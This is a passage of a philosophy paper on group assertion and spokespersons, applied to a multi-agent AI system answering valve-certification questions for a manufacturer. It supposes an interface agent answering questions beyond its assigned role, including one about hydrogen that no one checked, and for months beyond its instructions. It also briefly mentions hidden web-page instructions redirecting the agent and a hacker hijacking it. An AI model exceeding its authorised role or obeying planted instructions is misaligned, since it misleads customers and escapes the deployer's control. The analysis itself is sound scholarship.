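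She also argues that Tollefsen ties the spokesperson too closely to the group's plans. Suppose Philip Morris has one spokesperson, Maria, for Mondays and another, Terrence, for Tuesdays. If Maria calls in sick one Monday and Terrence takes her place, the company has still made the statement he delivers, even though it intended Maria to speak. Another spokesperson may have the job of turning what a meeting discussed into a legally sound statement, so her own legal judgement leads her to say some things. As for assurance, sceptical jurors may not take a company to have vouched for anything when it gives evidence against its business partner, but it has certainly testified.

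The objection about timing seems the strongest because it doesn't depend on any theory of what a group can intend. The objection about intention is weaker on its own, since someone could reply that the spokesperson's intention counts as the company's. Paterson (2019) answers this reply in *Group speakers*. A spokesperson also has intentions when she speaks for herself, so we need to know whom she is speaking for before we can say whose intention it is. Her intention therefore can't be what makes the group the speaker.

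### Marsili's revision

In *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, Marsili keeps Lackey's two kinds of group assertion, which he calls collective and proxy assertions. He also agrees that a spokesperson must actually have authority and must speak in virtue of it. He makes one small change to her account and one large one.

Marsili's small change removes the domain from the definition, because a spokesperson's authority can have limits that are unrelated to topic. A lawyer might have authority to speak for a company only at weekends, or only if she doesn't contradict its earlier statements. A police officer might speak for his department on any subject, but only in uniform. No definition could list all such limits, so Marsili asks only whether the spokesperson had authority to make the statement on the group's behalf in that context. When that is unclear, he accepts that it is equally unclear whether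 the group has asserted anything.

The larger change concerns the intention to convey. Marsili imagines a company, Nicotella, that knows its electronic cigarettes can explode. It advertises only that the smoke is safe, which is true, but the board wants customers to conclude that the devices are safe. Because of that intention, Lackey's definition counts the company as asserting that the devices are safe, although it has only implied it. Another invented company, Beautella, prints advice on its conditioner to use it with Beautella shampoo, knowing that the combination has no advantage. The label misleads customers, but Marsili classes it as advice, not assertion.

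Marsili replaces the intention with his own three conditions for individual assertion: uttering the content, presenting it as true and taking on a commitment to it. In a proxy assertion, the spokesperson takes on that commitment on the group's behalf, and she must have authority to do so and act in virtue of it. In a collective assertion, the members coordinate so that together they intentionally meet the same three conditions. Tollefsen had moved in this direction by 2020, when she proposed that a group asserts something only if the group is committed to its truth. Marsili's definition also gives sufficient conditions, while her proposal gives only a necessary one.

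If a customer asked about hydrogen and the interface agent replied, "Energy companies often buy valve V," the reply would suggest that the valve is suitable without saying so. Under Lackey's definition, that suggestion could count as the manufacturer's assertion. Under Marsili's, the manufacturer has asserted only that energy companies often buy the valve, though it may have misled the customer.

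### The hydrogen question

Now suppose the customer asks the interface agent whether valve V is also suitable for hydrogen. The agent replies, "Yes, valve V is suitable for hydrogen," without forwarding the question, so no checking agent consults the test records and the writing agent drafts nothing. No employee of the manufacturer has ever considered the question.

If the manufacturer is the principal, this resembles the Philip Morris case. On the deflationary view, the manufacturer has asserted nothing, because no member of the company has. But Philip Morris had told its spokesperson that smoking was safe no matter what, so her answer followed from the company's view. The interface agent has no such instruction, and the corrosion and frost tests give it no information about hydrogen. On Lackey's account, this makes the agent's answer worse, but the answer is still the manufacturer's. She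 accepts that Philip Morris had no basis for its claim about disease X either, and her definition covers improper assertions as well as proper ones.

Whether the agent had authority depends on what the manufacturer set it up to do. If the manufacturer deployed it to answer any question about its valves, hydrogen falls within its domain. But its role may have been only to send what the writing agent drafts. That limit is about how a sentence passes through the system rather than its topic, so Marsili's version of the condition handles it more easily than Lackey's. Such limits are to be expected in an orchestrated system, where each agent handles its own step in a sequence.

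The requirement to speak as a representative is easier to meet. The interface agent answers a customer in the manufacturer's chat window, and it has no private life in which to speak in another role. It might fail the condition if someone hid instructions in a web page that made it promote the valve for that person's own purposes. The agent would then resemble the whistleblower, who speaks for a purpose other than representing the company.

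The harder condition to meet is that the speaker reasonably intend to convey p. Answering "yes" to a plain question is a reasonable way to convey the answer, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have the intentions that give words their meaning. If they are right, and group assertion does require the speaker to have this intention, then the manufacturer has asserted nothing, however much authority it gave the agent.

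A defender of Lackey could point out that the condition requires only an intention to express some content, without the further aims about the hearer's beliefs that Grice's theory includes. Suppose the interface agent writes "yes" because that answers the question, and would have written "no" if its instructions had listed hydrogen among the unsuitable uses. It then has something that functions partly as an intention does. Those who think intentions require a mind will not accept this as enough.

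Another option is to look for the intention in the manufacturer, whose staff certainly meant the system to answer customers. Paterson's discussion of a union negotiator shows the difficulty. The union may plan to accept any deal that meets its demands, but when the negotiator says "we accept", the other side has to recognise an intention to accept this particular deal. Similarly, a general plan to answer customers is not an intention to convey that valve V is suitable for hydrogen, and nobody at the manufacturer had that specific intention.

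Paterson concludes that the speaker is whoever is responsible for the speech act in the relevant way. A group that authorises a representative takes responsibility in advance for what she will say, within certain bounds, even if it doesn't know the details. On this view, the manufacturer's deliberate act was deploying the system. But Paterson claims only that the speaker need not have the communicative intention, not that a speech act can lack one. In her examples, a human proxy has it. There may be no such intention behind the hydrogen answer, so her argument doesn't settle the case.

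Marsili's definition of proxy assertion offers a better replacement, because it doesn't mention intention. The agent's reply has an explicit content and presents it as true, and the commitment falls on the manufacturer. The definition still needs a way to exclude accidents, such as a faulty screen that flashes "yes" at random, and Butlin and Viebahn's idea of a descriptive function could provide one. The interface agent's replies have the function of informing customers, which the random flash lacks. On this combined account, the manufacturer asserts that p when an output whose function is to inform explicitly presents p as true, and the manufacturer has authorized the system to commit it to such claims. Someone who thinks a commitment must be undertaken deliberately can follow Paterson and treat deploying the system as the deliberate act.

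If the agent had authority to answer and the combined account is right, the interface agent is a bad spokesperson, and the manufacturer has asserted that valve V is suitable for hydrogen and must retract the claim if it is false. Under Hughes's conditions, the manufacturer did not make this assertion, because it had no intention for the agent to convey. Tollefsen's conditions are not met for the same reason. Her requirement that the group not object raises a further problem, because the manufacturer might find the exchange in the log a week later and object after the customer has installed the valve. If, as Meijers suggests, an authorised speaker can settle the group's view, the valve's suitability became the manufacturer's official position as soon as the agent said yes. That is plausible for a president, but much less so for an agent whose job is to answer customers.

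The manufacturer might even have a contrary view that nobody there remembers. Ball suggests that an organisation might still believe the contents of a policy whose author has left and which no current member has read. If an old data sheet in the manufacturer's files lists valve V as unsuitable for hydrogen, the company may believe that V is unsuitable while asserting the opposite. Lackey's definition allows this because it doesn't require a group to believe what it asserts.

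If the agent had no authority to answer, it is a rogue, and Lackey would attribute the assertion to the agent itself. If the rogue is human, the customer can still hold that person to the claim. But if the interface agent cannot assert, nobody has asserted that the valve is suitable, even though the customer received the same sentence. This leaves open whether the manufacturer could disavow the statement.

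All of this assumes that the manufacturer is the principal. If the principal is instead the team of agents, the interface agent is a member of that team, and a deflationist can treat it as a suitable member. The hydrogen answer is then not a counterexample to the deflationary view, though the view still requires that the interface agent can make assertions.

### Several agents and one sentence

The original valve answer doesn't meet Lackey's definition of a coordinated assertion, even though several agents contributed to it. The three checking agents worked separately and reported to the orchestrator, and the writing agent wrote the sentence alone. A checking agent that judged the frost condition "not met" didn't intend to convey that the valve is certified. Matching reports wouldn't amount to a coordinated assertion either. Demonstrators who shout a slogan together are coordinating, but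 three agents that each write "met" without knowing of one another are not.

A design in which several writing agents share a document would come closer. Suppose each agent can read the instructions, the reports and the sentence so far. One writes "Yes, valve V", another adds "is certified", and a third finishes with "for outdoor use". They adjust their words to one another's, as the tourists do with their message in the sand. If the orchestrator instead ordered two or three words from each agent and never showed it the whole sentence, only the orchestrator would be coordinating the words, and the agents could not all intend to convey the finished claim.

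Even with the shared document, the definition requires all the agents to intend to convey the claim together, so the same doubt about intention arises for each of them. Marsili requires the members to act "intentionally", but he notes that anyone who thinks a group can assert without intending to may drop that word. The definition then requires only that the agents together utter the sentence, present it as true and commit themselves to it. Commitment is the remaining difficulty, because it may be impossible to sanction a team that has nothing to lose.

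The drafting agents might also be speaking for someone else. In Paterson's variations on Lackey's examples, a few tourists write the message for a larger party while the others look for food, or a team drafts an article on behalf of other people. The larger party is then the one calling for help, even if most of its members don't know the message's contents. Similarly, agents that compose an answer for a manufacturer's customers could jointly act as the manufacturer's spokesperson. The answer would then be an authority-based assertion by the manufacturer, regardless of what kind of act the agents had jointly performed.

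In *What Are Group Speech Acts?*, Ludwig (2020) draws his main division between collective acts, such as singing "Happy Birthday", and acts through a proxy. Ball thinks Lackey's version of this division concerns only how a group expresses a content, and that the assertion is of the same kind either way. The valve example supports Ball on this point. The customer receives the same claim, "Yes, valve V is certified for outdoor use", whether one agent or three wrote it, and the same facts about authority determine whether the claim is the manufacturer's.

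## Where does the authority to speak for a group come from?

Lackey and Marsili both require a spokesperson to have authority, so whether the interface agent speaks for anyone depends on how a speaker gets that authority. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote the agent's instructions, the software started sending it customers' questions, and customers started reading its replies, all without a meeting to appoint it. Ludwig thinks a spokesperson's authority exists only because people collectively accept it, but Lackey thinks a speaker can have authority even if neither the group nor the audience accepts it.

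### Rooks, banknotes and press secretaries

Ludwig starts from the rules of games. The rules of chess are constitutive, which means that playing chess consists in intentionally following them. Two people who had never heard of chess wouldn't be playing it, even if they happened to move pieces in a sequence that the rules allow. Traffic laws aren't constitutive of driving, because people would drive without them. People can also create new facts by following constitutive rules. For example, a judge who says "I hereby sentence you to life in prison without parole" in the right circumstances thereby sentences the defendant.

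The rules of chess specify how a rook moves but not which object is the rook. Players who have lost a rook can use a bottle cap instead, as long as they both treat that cap as the rook. Being a rook is therefore a status function, a function that something can perform only because people collectively accept that it has that function. So is being a $20 bill. A gun, by contrast, fires because of how it is built, regardless of what anyone accepts. Collective acceptance doesn't require an explicit agreement. It is enough that the participants intend to do something together and that these intentions, which philosophers call we-intentions, are directed at the same objects.

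Some status functions belong to agents, who must intentionally exercise their agency to perform them. Ludwig calls these status roles, and his examples include judges, senators and professors. Actions taken in these roles can have a status of their own. For example, a notary's stamp makes an agreement official, and if a homeowner abroad gives someone power of attorney, that person's signature completes the sale of the house.

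A spokesperson also has a status role. The practice of using spokespersons allows one person to speak for another, and the principal chooses who by authorising someone. The audience must understand and accept this practice, including how people get the role, and must know that the principal has authorised this particular speaker. The spokesperson's words then function to commit the principal just as if he had spoken himself.

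An interface agent may be unable to hold a status role, because that takes intentional action, and critics such as Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have the intentions that speaking requires. But a thing can have a status function without having intentions, as a $20 bill does. If the manufacturer and its customers treat the agent's replies as committing the manufacturer, the replies could have that status function even if the agent, like a notary's stamp, is not a spokesperson. This adapts Ludwig's theory, since he distinguishes spokespersons from written messages and tape recordings. A spokesperson's words take their meaning from her own intentions and situation. If Kevin Lewis had said "neither I nor any White House official under me", people would have thought he was talking about himself, not Obama. The interface agent is like Lewis in one respect, because when it writes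 "I have checked the records", customers take "I" to mean the assistant, not the company.

### What the proxy does and what the principal does

Richard Nixon's spokesman once denied that anyone had put a personnel decision before the president. Suppose the denial was false and both men knew it. Ludwig says Nixon would be the one lying, because nobody expects a spokesman to believe what he says on a president's behalf. The spokesman's job is to present Nixon as claiming that something is true. He is sincere if he believes he is saying what Nixon wants to say through him.

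Ludwig concludes that neither Nixon nor his spokesman asserted anything in the basic sense, which requires a person to speak in his own voice. The spokesman asserted something on Nixon's behalf, and Nixon asserted it through the spokesman. These are two different extensions of the basic idea. A principal can be asleep or even dead when his spokesperson speaks. He has already contributed by appointing her and telling her what to convey, much as a general acts through the army he commands.

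Groups add a complication, because Ludwig doesn't think a group is an agent over and above its members. Obama could have made his denial himself instead of through a spokesperson, but a chess club can't speak for itself. When the club announces a tournament, its members commit themselves to treating the announcement as settled when they plan. The announcement is sincere if they really are jointly committed to acting on it, even if some privately disagree with it. Ludwig compares this to a legal fiction. Some jurisdictions issue an adopted child a new birth certificate naming the adoptive parents as the birth parents, which brings the family under the existing rules without rewriting them.

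When spokespersons choose their own words, as they often do, the principal asserts only the gist. In a 2015 television interview about the Islamic State, the US State Department's Marie Harf said, "I think there's a few stages here." Ludwig says a reporter could say that the Obama administration claimed to have a plan in several stages, but not that it claimed Harf thinks there are a few. Similarly, if the interface agent wrote "I think you'll be pleased: valve V is certified for outdoor use", the manufacturer's claim would be about the valve, not about what the agent thinks.

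On Ludwig's account, a principal asserts a claim only if it intends to represent either that claim or something from which the claim straightforwardly follows. This causes trouble in the valve case, where the manufacturer intends to tell customers which valves meet its rule, but nobody there had valve V in mind. The answer "Yes, valve V is certified for outdoor use" follows from the rule and the test records if V passed both tests, but not if it failed the frost test. If it failed, the manufacturer seems to have asserted nothing. A company that spoke only through such a system would then never assert anything false about certification, which can't be right.

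Ludwig remarks in passing that a principal can give someone the authority to make policy by announcing it, as a general power of attorney lets its holder bind the person who signed it. A group can then assert things it never intended. If the manufacturer gave the system this kind of authority over questions of certification, the manufacturer has asserted the system's wrong answers as well as its right ones. But it might not have given the system that authority over questions about hydrogen, in which case "Yes, valve V is suitable for hydrogen" would not be the manufacturer's claim.

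### Jane and the police department

Lackey's objections to the theory concern people who refuse to accept a spokesperson. She imagines a town where nearly everyone is sexist. The police chief, who alone has the power to appoint a spokesperson for a murder investigation, appoints a woman named Jane, and the townspeople won't listen to her. Lackey thinks Jane has clearly made assertions for the department. If the audience's acceptance were necessary, a sexist town could prevent any woman from being a spokesperson, and a statement Jane made today might not become the department's until years later, when attitudes had improved. Townsend might say instead that the town has silenced the department.

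Lackey also imagines that Jane's fellow officers reject the policy that allows a woman to speak for them. She says Jane still speaks for the department if its rules don't require the officers' agreement.

Ludwig argued in earlier work that people accept a group's arrangements when they join it. Lackey answers with the example of a recruit who joins a department only because he rejects its sexist policies and wants to undermine them. He collects his salary and has the same powers as the other officers, but he doesn't accept those policies in any ordinary sense. If joining counts as acceptance even in his case, then "acceptance" no longer means anything.

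Ludwig gives a better reply in *Proxy Assertion*. The police chief's power to appoint a spokesperson comes from a legal system, and the people who sustain that system far outnumber the townspeople and officers who ignore Jane. A law is still a law when some people ignore it, though there would be no laws if hardly anyone accepted the system.

This reply seems to answer both objections, but it weakens the requirement that the audience accept the spokesperson, because the particular listeners no longer matter much as long as a wider community upholds the institution. The reply also works best for groups that belong to such institutions, such as police departments and companies, and less well for an informal group of friends, which has no legal system behind its choice of spokesperson.

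Lackey also gives acceptance some role. She considers a king who has the legal authority to speak for a nation that no longer wants a monarchy. He speaks for the nation as long as people still regard him as king, even if they are unhappy about it. But if opposition becomes so great that it is unclear whether the nation still has a king, it is also unclear whether he speaks for it. So both philosophers think that a whole society can remove a spokesperson's authority, though a few dissenters can't.

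### Other ways to get authority

For Lackey, agreement is only one of several ways to acquire the authority to speak for a group:

- Members can grant it, as when a philosophy department elects a chair to speak about hiring or a group signs a contract with a lawyer.
- A speaker can have it by tradition or inheritance. A monarch may speak for citizens who were born in the country and never accepted the monarchy.
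- It can grow out of a lack of objection. When a protester named Mary first tells reporters what "we" object to, she is only giving her own view of what the protesters think. If she keeps doing so and nobody objects, at some point she becomes their spokesperson.
- Someone can seize it, as rebels do when they take over a government.

Lackey leaves open whether this authority also has moral sources. For example, parents might have the authority to speak for very young children even in a society that had always denied it.

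Lackey criticises Tollefsen for requiring that a group not object to what its spokesperson says. Mary's case is consistent with this criticism, because the protesters' past silence gives her the standing to speak for them, and she can then make a statement without anyone waiting to see whether they object to it. Ludwig is more suspicious of silence. He thinks Hughes and Tollefsen confuse speaking in a group's interests with speaking as its representative. A neighbour who complains about the landlord may help all the tenants, and they may be glad she did, without her being their representative.

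Lackey also distinguishes authority from mere power. If severe trauma has left people unable to object, a speaker may not gain authority from their silence. In the valve system, suppose the manufacturer's instructions allow the interface agent only to send what the writing agent drafts, but it has been answering extra questions by itself for six months. If staff read those answers every week and didn't object, the agent resembles Mary. If nobody read the answers in the log, nobody was in a position to object, and it's hard to see how the silence could have given the agent any authority.

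Seizure is the hardest source of authority to explain without acceptance. A hacker who takes over the interface agent for an hour can send customers whatever he likes, but few people would say he has the authority to speak for the manufacturer. Rebels who hold a capital for an hour don't have the authority to speak for the country either. They seem to acquire it when enough officials, citizens and foreign governments deal with them as the government, even reluctantly. That looks a lot like Ludwig's collective acceptance. The most defensible position probably combines the two views, so that authority can arise in any of Lackey's ways but lasts only while some wider community treats the speaker as having it.

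### One kind of group assertion or two?

Lackey, Ludwig and Marsili hold that there are two kinds of group assertion, one in which members coordinate and one in which a spokesperson represents them. Garibay Garcia (2025), in *Authority and group assertion*, calls this the disjunctive view and rejects it. He argues that only the authority to assert on behalf of a group distinguishes group assertions from individual ones. On his view, speakers make a group assertion only if they exercise this authority, whether they speak alone or together.

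One argument against the disjunctive view is that it leaves out the "radically collaborative" assertions that some research groups make. *Against Authorship*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives multi-site medical trials and high-energy physics as examples of radically collaborative research, in which there is no unified perspective from which anyone could justify the claims. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson listed 5,154 authors. It is hard to believe that they all jointly intended to convey each sentence of it.

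A defender of the disjunctive view could say that the people who drafted such a paper were spokespersons for the rest, since Lackey allows several people to share that role. The argument against the view is stronger if nobody speaks for the others. Suppose forty hospitals each write up their own part of a trial, and the conclusion holds only if all forty parts are correct. Lackey treats separately written parts as a collection of individual assertions, but no single hospital could answer for the conclusion. Some AI systems come close to this. When subagents save their work directly to a shared file system, there may be no agent that has read everything the finished report depends on.

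Garibay Garcia's other argument is that the disjunctive view can't exclude groups that are proxies for individuals. An actor might hire three publicists to deny a rumour about him. They compose the denial together, and all of them intend to convey it. This looks like a coordinated group assertion, but the denial belongs to the actor, who is not a group. Lackey could require that the members not be speaking on someone else's behalf. But then, on her view too, whether a group has asserted anything would depend on whom the speakers represent, which supports Garibay Garcia's view.

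His account has more trouble with Lackey's stranded tourists, since nobody seems to have authorised them to speak for the group. A natural answer is that a group's members need no permission from anyone else when they all act together.

Garibay Garcia's doctoral thesis, *Groups can speak* (2025), extends the account to every kind of group speech act. It also argues that anyone who thinks groups can perform speech acts over and above those of their members must also accept that groups can have mental states over and above those of their members. A group's belief could then reside partly in something other than its members. If that is right, the manufacturer's belief that valve V is certified might reside in a data sheet, or perhaps in the valve system's records. Ludwig can resist this conclusion because he uses "assert" in an extended sense for groups and explains it through their members'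 commitments.

### Who authorised the interface agent?

The interface agent might get its authority from the developer who wrote the software, the deployer who gave it instructions, the other agents in the team, or the customers who accept its answers. These sources don't all give it authority to speak for the same principal. The deployer is the obvious candidate to authorise statements on behalf of the manufacturer, while the other agents could at most authorise statements on behalf of the team.

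| Possible source | Ludwig's theory | Lackey's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's code | Not enough; it can only build the role | Not enough |
| Deployer's instructions | Enough, if people accept the practice and customers know whose agent it is | Enough, as a grant |
| The other agents | Enough only if they can share intentions and authorise a speaker together | Enough only if they can grant authority, or could have objected and did not |
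| Customers' acceptance | Necessary in some form, but not enough | Neither necessary nor enough |

A developer's code determines which agent can send messages to customers, but that ability doesn't by itself give the agent authority to speak for someone. Work on software authority is mostly about what agents may do. *AuthorityLens* (2026), for instance, describes a banking system in which one agent, the Case Handler, can make payments directly. The paper uses "principal" to mean whoever holds such authority, which may be the agent itself, rather than the party the agent represents.

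The study does show why it matters how the deployer configures the software. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has three settings, "Ask for approval", "Approve for me" and "Full Access", and the structure of authority can differ fundamentally between them. *AuthorityLens* therefore measures authority separately for each configuration of a system. A configuration can also stay the same while individual agents start and stop. This fits the idea of a role, since an interface agent started tomorrow can have the same authority as today's.

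The deployer's instructions are the most plausible source of this authority, and both theories accept them as one. If the manufacturer made an employee approve every answer, each sentence would be close to a prepared statement. If it let the system answer freely, it would have to stand behind answers that no employee had seen. Williams and Bayne call this attitude blanket endorsement. A manufacturer would not have that attitude if it told customers to treat every answer as unconfirmed until an employee had checked it, even if it had instructed the system to answer every question.

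The agents are much less likely to have authorised anyone. A chess club's members authorise their spokesperson jointly, and Ludwig counts even those who voted for another candidate, because they took part and accepted the result. The checking agents in the valve system took part in no such process. They returned their reports to the orchestrator and may have had no information that an interface agent existed. Their silence isn't evidence of authorisation either, because they had no way to object. An engineer could program the agents to elect a spokesperson, but on Ludwig's theory the vote would count only if the agents intended to do something together by voting.

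Customers' acceptance has the opposite problem, because it is easy to get. Someone who copies the manufacturer's website and adds a fake assistant might convince thousands of customers, but the manufacturer wouldn't have asserted anything the assistant told them. Some philosophers think an audience can give a speaker authority by going along with her. This is one explanation of how people without authority succeed in performing speech acts that seem to require it, as when a bystander at an accident gives orders and everyone obeys. *Authority, accommodation, and illocutionary success* (2025) argues that no such explanation is necessary, because a speech act can succeed without being felicitous, or properly performed. Even if the explanation is right, the bystander's authority is over the people who obey her, whereas customers who go along with a fake assistant would have to be able to commit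 the manufacturer, which had no part in the exchange. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the law can hold a principal to an agent's apparent authority, but only if the principal's own words or conduct represented the agent as having it.

### The whole team as a proxy

If the deployer's instructions are the only real source of authority, the team of agents may never assert anything as a group. The manufacturer gave the team the job of telling customers things on the manufacturer's behalf, so the team would be a collective proxy, like the actor's three publicists. Arora's idea that people assert things through machines would then apply to all the agents at once, regardless of which one wrote the sentence.

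The answer "Yes, valve V is certified for outdoor use" would still be a group assertion, but the group would be the manufacturer, not the team of agents. Suppose that a plumber who works alone deploys an identical system to answer her customers, and its agents produce the same sentence in the same way. On Garibay Garcia's account, that answer is not a group assertion, because the agents have the authority to speak for only one person.

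On this view, the number of agents and the way they work together don't affect who is speaking. Many people will find that too deflating, but the same is true of groups of people. If a press office of twenty spends a week writing a statement for a senator, the statement is still the senator's. Paterson's view that a speaker is whoever has the relevant responsibilities leads to the same conclusion, as long as the customer's complaint goes to the manufacturer and nobody expects the agents to answer it.

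The conclusion doesn't hold for every possible system, though, because the party that grants authority can differ from the party the speaker represents. A lawyer appointed by a court to represent a child speaks for the child, not the court. A company can set up an independent safety panel, pay its members and choose its chair, and still agree that the panel's findings are not the company's. A deployer could try to do the same with agents. The manufacturer might instruct the interface agent to write, "The review team finds that valve V meets both conditions. This is the team's finding and not the manufacturer's."

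On Lackey's view, that instruction might be enough to authorise the agent to speak for the team, since a group's members don't have to accept their spokesperson. But even an authorised spokesperson needs a group to represent. A company could also use such an arrangement to attribute its claims to a party that can't be held accountable for them, unlike a human safety panel, whose members can defend its findings or resign over them.

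Ludwig's theory is more demanding, because it holds that a group speaks sincerely through a proxy only if its members are jointly committed to acting in accordance with what the proxy says. If the interface agent announces that the review team finds valve V to meet both conditions, all the checking agents, including the one that reported "not met" for frost, would have to treat that as settled in their later work. They could do so only if the finding reached them, but the orchestrator in the valve system sends its finding only to the writing agent.

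## Must the members commit themselves jointly?

In Ludwig's theory, joint commitment is a condition of sincerity, but other philosophers give it a larger role. Margaret Gilbert, who has developed the idea since the 1980s, thinks a belief is the group's own because its members are jointly committed to it, and Miranda Fricker uses joint commitment to explain how a group gives testimony. If a group can't make a claim without a joint commitment, the team of agents in the valve system probably can't make claims, because its checking agents never exchange messages with each other.

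### How people commit each other

Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, starts from ordinary decisions. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, then absent-mindedly walks the other way. When she notices, she criticises herself for going against a decision she had not changed. Her decision committed her even if she made it on a whim, but she could have freed herself at any time by changing her mind.

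In a joint commitment, two or more people together commit all of them "as one". In the basic case, each openly expresses readiness for the commitment, and it is common knowledge among them that they have all done so. A review of Gilbert's 2014 book *Joint Commitment* roughly glosses common knowledge as A and B both truly believing something, A truly believing that B believes it, and so on. If Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily answers "Yes! Let's", that is enough to commit them jointly.

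People can also commit themselves to a process that produces further commitments. Jane tells her husband Tom to decide where they go, and he says "Okay!" When he picks a place, they are both committed to going there, although Jane didn't choose it.

A moral duty to cooperate isn't enough to jointly commit people in Gilbert's sense, because the commitment has to come from their own wills. If two particular people can save someone from drowning only by working out a plan together, they may be morally required to make one, but that duty doesn't jointly commit them.

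Normally, no party can cancel a joint commitment alone. *intuitions about joint commitment* quotes Gilbert's example of Ned and Olive, who plan to hike to the top of a hill. Ned privately decides to go only halfway. On the way up they meet Pam, and Olive tells her they intend to reach the top. Olive seems to be right, and Gilbert takes this as evidence that Ned could not cancel their intention by changing his mind.

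The parties can agree on easier terms. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) describes Patty and Fred, who meet on Fifth Avenue and walk together for as long as it suits them both, so either can stop at any time. But if José and Marta are walking to the bank together and José suddenly stops, Marta has the standing to demand that he continue and to rebuke him if he doesn't. A bystander doesn't obviously have that standing. Gilbert argues that Marta has it because she co-authored the commitment and so helped to determine what José ought to do. This standing isn't a moral permission, since people who agree to do something wrong together have the standing to hold each other to it even though they shouldn't.

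### From commitment to group belief

Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, explains group belief by joint acceptance. She proposes this in place of the obvious account, which she calls summative, that a group believes something if most of its members do. In her later terms, people collectively believe that p if and only if they are jointly committed to believe p "as a body", which means they must together act and speak as a single believer would. If Betty and Joe are jointly committed in this way to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician, Betty must not look amazed when he tells her he is about to prove an important theorem.

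The members of a group need not themselves believe what the group believes. In Gilbert's example, which Townsend discusses, Mark asserts that a defensive war is justified, and Roz assents. They may then believe this as a pair, even if neither believes it personally. Gilbert calls jointly committed people a "plural subject", but she doesn't mean that they form a new centre of consciousness. A team of AI agents would therefore not need a mind of its own to have a group belief, but its members would have to meet the conditions of her account.

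On this view, someone who tells outsiders "We believe that p" makes a joint commitment public. Meijers thinks that such statements can't be bundles of individual ones, because the members have obligations to each other. If NASA's managers agree to launch a shuttle together, each has a right to demand that the others do their part, and separate intentions could not create that right. He also points out that when the management promises to do everything possible to bring the shuttle back safely, the promise stays in force even if other people replace the managers.

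This may not amount to belief. Meijers says that a group's assertion expresses acceptance, which means adopting a proposition as a premise for planning, partly for practical reasons. A cautious investor might plan on the assumption that the Dow Jones Index will fall while believing that it will rise. Townsend has a related worry that doing something "as a body" sounds unlike really believing. In *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*, he suggests that the members should instead be jointly committed to p as true. Lackey objects that joint commitment can't distinguish a group's beliefs from its lies and bullshit.

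That objection is serious for a theory of group belief but less serious for a theory of group assertion, since liars assert things too. Acceptance also suits machines better than belief does. Engineers could make the orchestrator treat every missing test record as a failed test. The answer "Valve V is not certified" would then rest on a premise adopted for safety, like the investor's, and no agent would need to judge that the valve had failed.

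### Commitment to being trustworthy

According to Lackey, Fricker thinks that a group that testifies is constituted at least partly by its members' joint commitment to trustworthiness. The commitment may concern a single question or a range of questions, such as those within the group's expertise or official remit.

Lackey replies that Fricker confuses testifying with testifying well. Liars testify without any commitment to trustworthiness, and so do deceptive companies and governments. Fricker relies on Edward Craig's distinction between an informant and a mere source of information, such as footprints in the sand. But Philip Morris was surely more than a mere source when it said that smoking was safe. It is also hard to see how anyone could hold the company responsible for the deception if it didn't testify.

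Someone could defend Fricker with Gilbert's sense of commitment, which determines what people ought to do but need not motivate them. Marta and José might be jointly committed to walking to the bank together while she secretly plans to start a quarrel on the way and he plans to complain about his knee. Similarly, the managers of a deceptive company might be jointly committed to trustworthiness and be violating that commitment. This defense works for some deceivers, but not for managers who agreed in private to mislead the public, because they never expressed any readiness to be trustworthy. People most want to hold a company responsible for lies of this kind, so Lackey's objection succeeds against Fricker's requirement.

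Fricker also makes a weaker claim, that groups with this commitment are "pre-eminently suited" to the relations of trust that characterise testimony. Lackey rejects this too, because she thinks they characterise only good testimony. Fricker's claim is plausible if it is limited to good testimony, but then it concerns when the valve customer should rely on an answer, not whether anyone has asserted anything. If a manufacturer programmed its system to recommend valve V regardless of the test records, the manufacturer would still be telling customers that the valve was certified.

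### A yes that every checking agent rejects

Suppose the manufacturer adopts a new rule: a valve is certified for outdoor use exactly when it has passed a pressure test and a cold test and its certificate is in date. Each of the three checking agents judges all three conditions, and the orchestrator accepts the majority judgment on each condition.

| | Pressure test passed? | Cold test passed? | Certificate in date? | Certified for outdoor use? |
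|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| System's answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the system tells the customer, "Yes, valve V is certified for outdoor use." If the orchestrator had asked the checking agents directly whether the valve was certified for outdoor use, all three would have said no.

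This is an example of what Christian List and Philip Pettit call the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' majority view on every question or keep its views consistent, but it can't be certain of doing both. If the orchestrator had put all four questions to a vote, it would have accepted the three conditions and denied what follows from them. The valve system avoids the contradiction by never putting the fourth question to a vote.

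With two conditions, unanimous rejection couldn't happen under the old rule, because any two majorities of three agents share at least one agent, who accepts both conditions. With three conditions, each agent can reject a different one, so every condition has a majority but no agent accepts all three. Requiring larger majorities doesn't solve the problem. If each condition needs the support of at least a fraction t of the agents, the same pattern can arise whenever there are at least 1/(1 − t) conditions, given enough agents. For a 90% majority, that means at least ten conditions.

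In *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, Pettigrew (2022) describes a hundred testers who watch a batch of pencil sharpeners go through 100 safety tests. Each tester believes that the batch passed every test except one, and the exception is different for each tester. No tester believes that the batch is safe, although for each test, 99 of them believe that the batch passed. Pettigrew thinks that the group nevertheless believes that the batch is safe.

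That seems reasonable for the pencil sharpeners, but the valve's majorities are much narrower. Suppose that each condition has a 50% chance of holding before anyone checks, that each checking agent judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, and that all the conditions and errors are independent. When the vote on a condition is two to one, two opposing votes cancel out, leaving an 80% probability that the condition holds. The probability that all three hold is 0.8³, or about 51%. If the agents had unanimously accepted every condition, that probability would have been about 95%, yet the customer would have received the same sentence. With agents that are right 75% of the time, the split votes leave only a 42% chance that the valve qualifies, so the system's "yes" is more likely false than true.

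Accounts differ on how the vote affects the team's claim. A deflationist who regards the checking agents as the suitable members must conclude that the team hasn't asserted that the valve is certified. Someone who picks the interface agent instead can still say that the team asserted this, but then the agents that examined the evidence no longer matter. For Lackey, the votes are irrelevant as long as the interface agent has authority to speak. Her account of group belief, as Pettigrew describes it, requires that a significant percentage of the members believe the proposition and that their reasons, taken together, are not substantively incoherent. On her two accounts, the team could therefore assert that the valve is certified without believing it.

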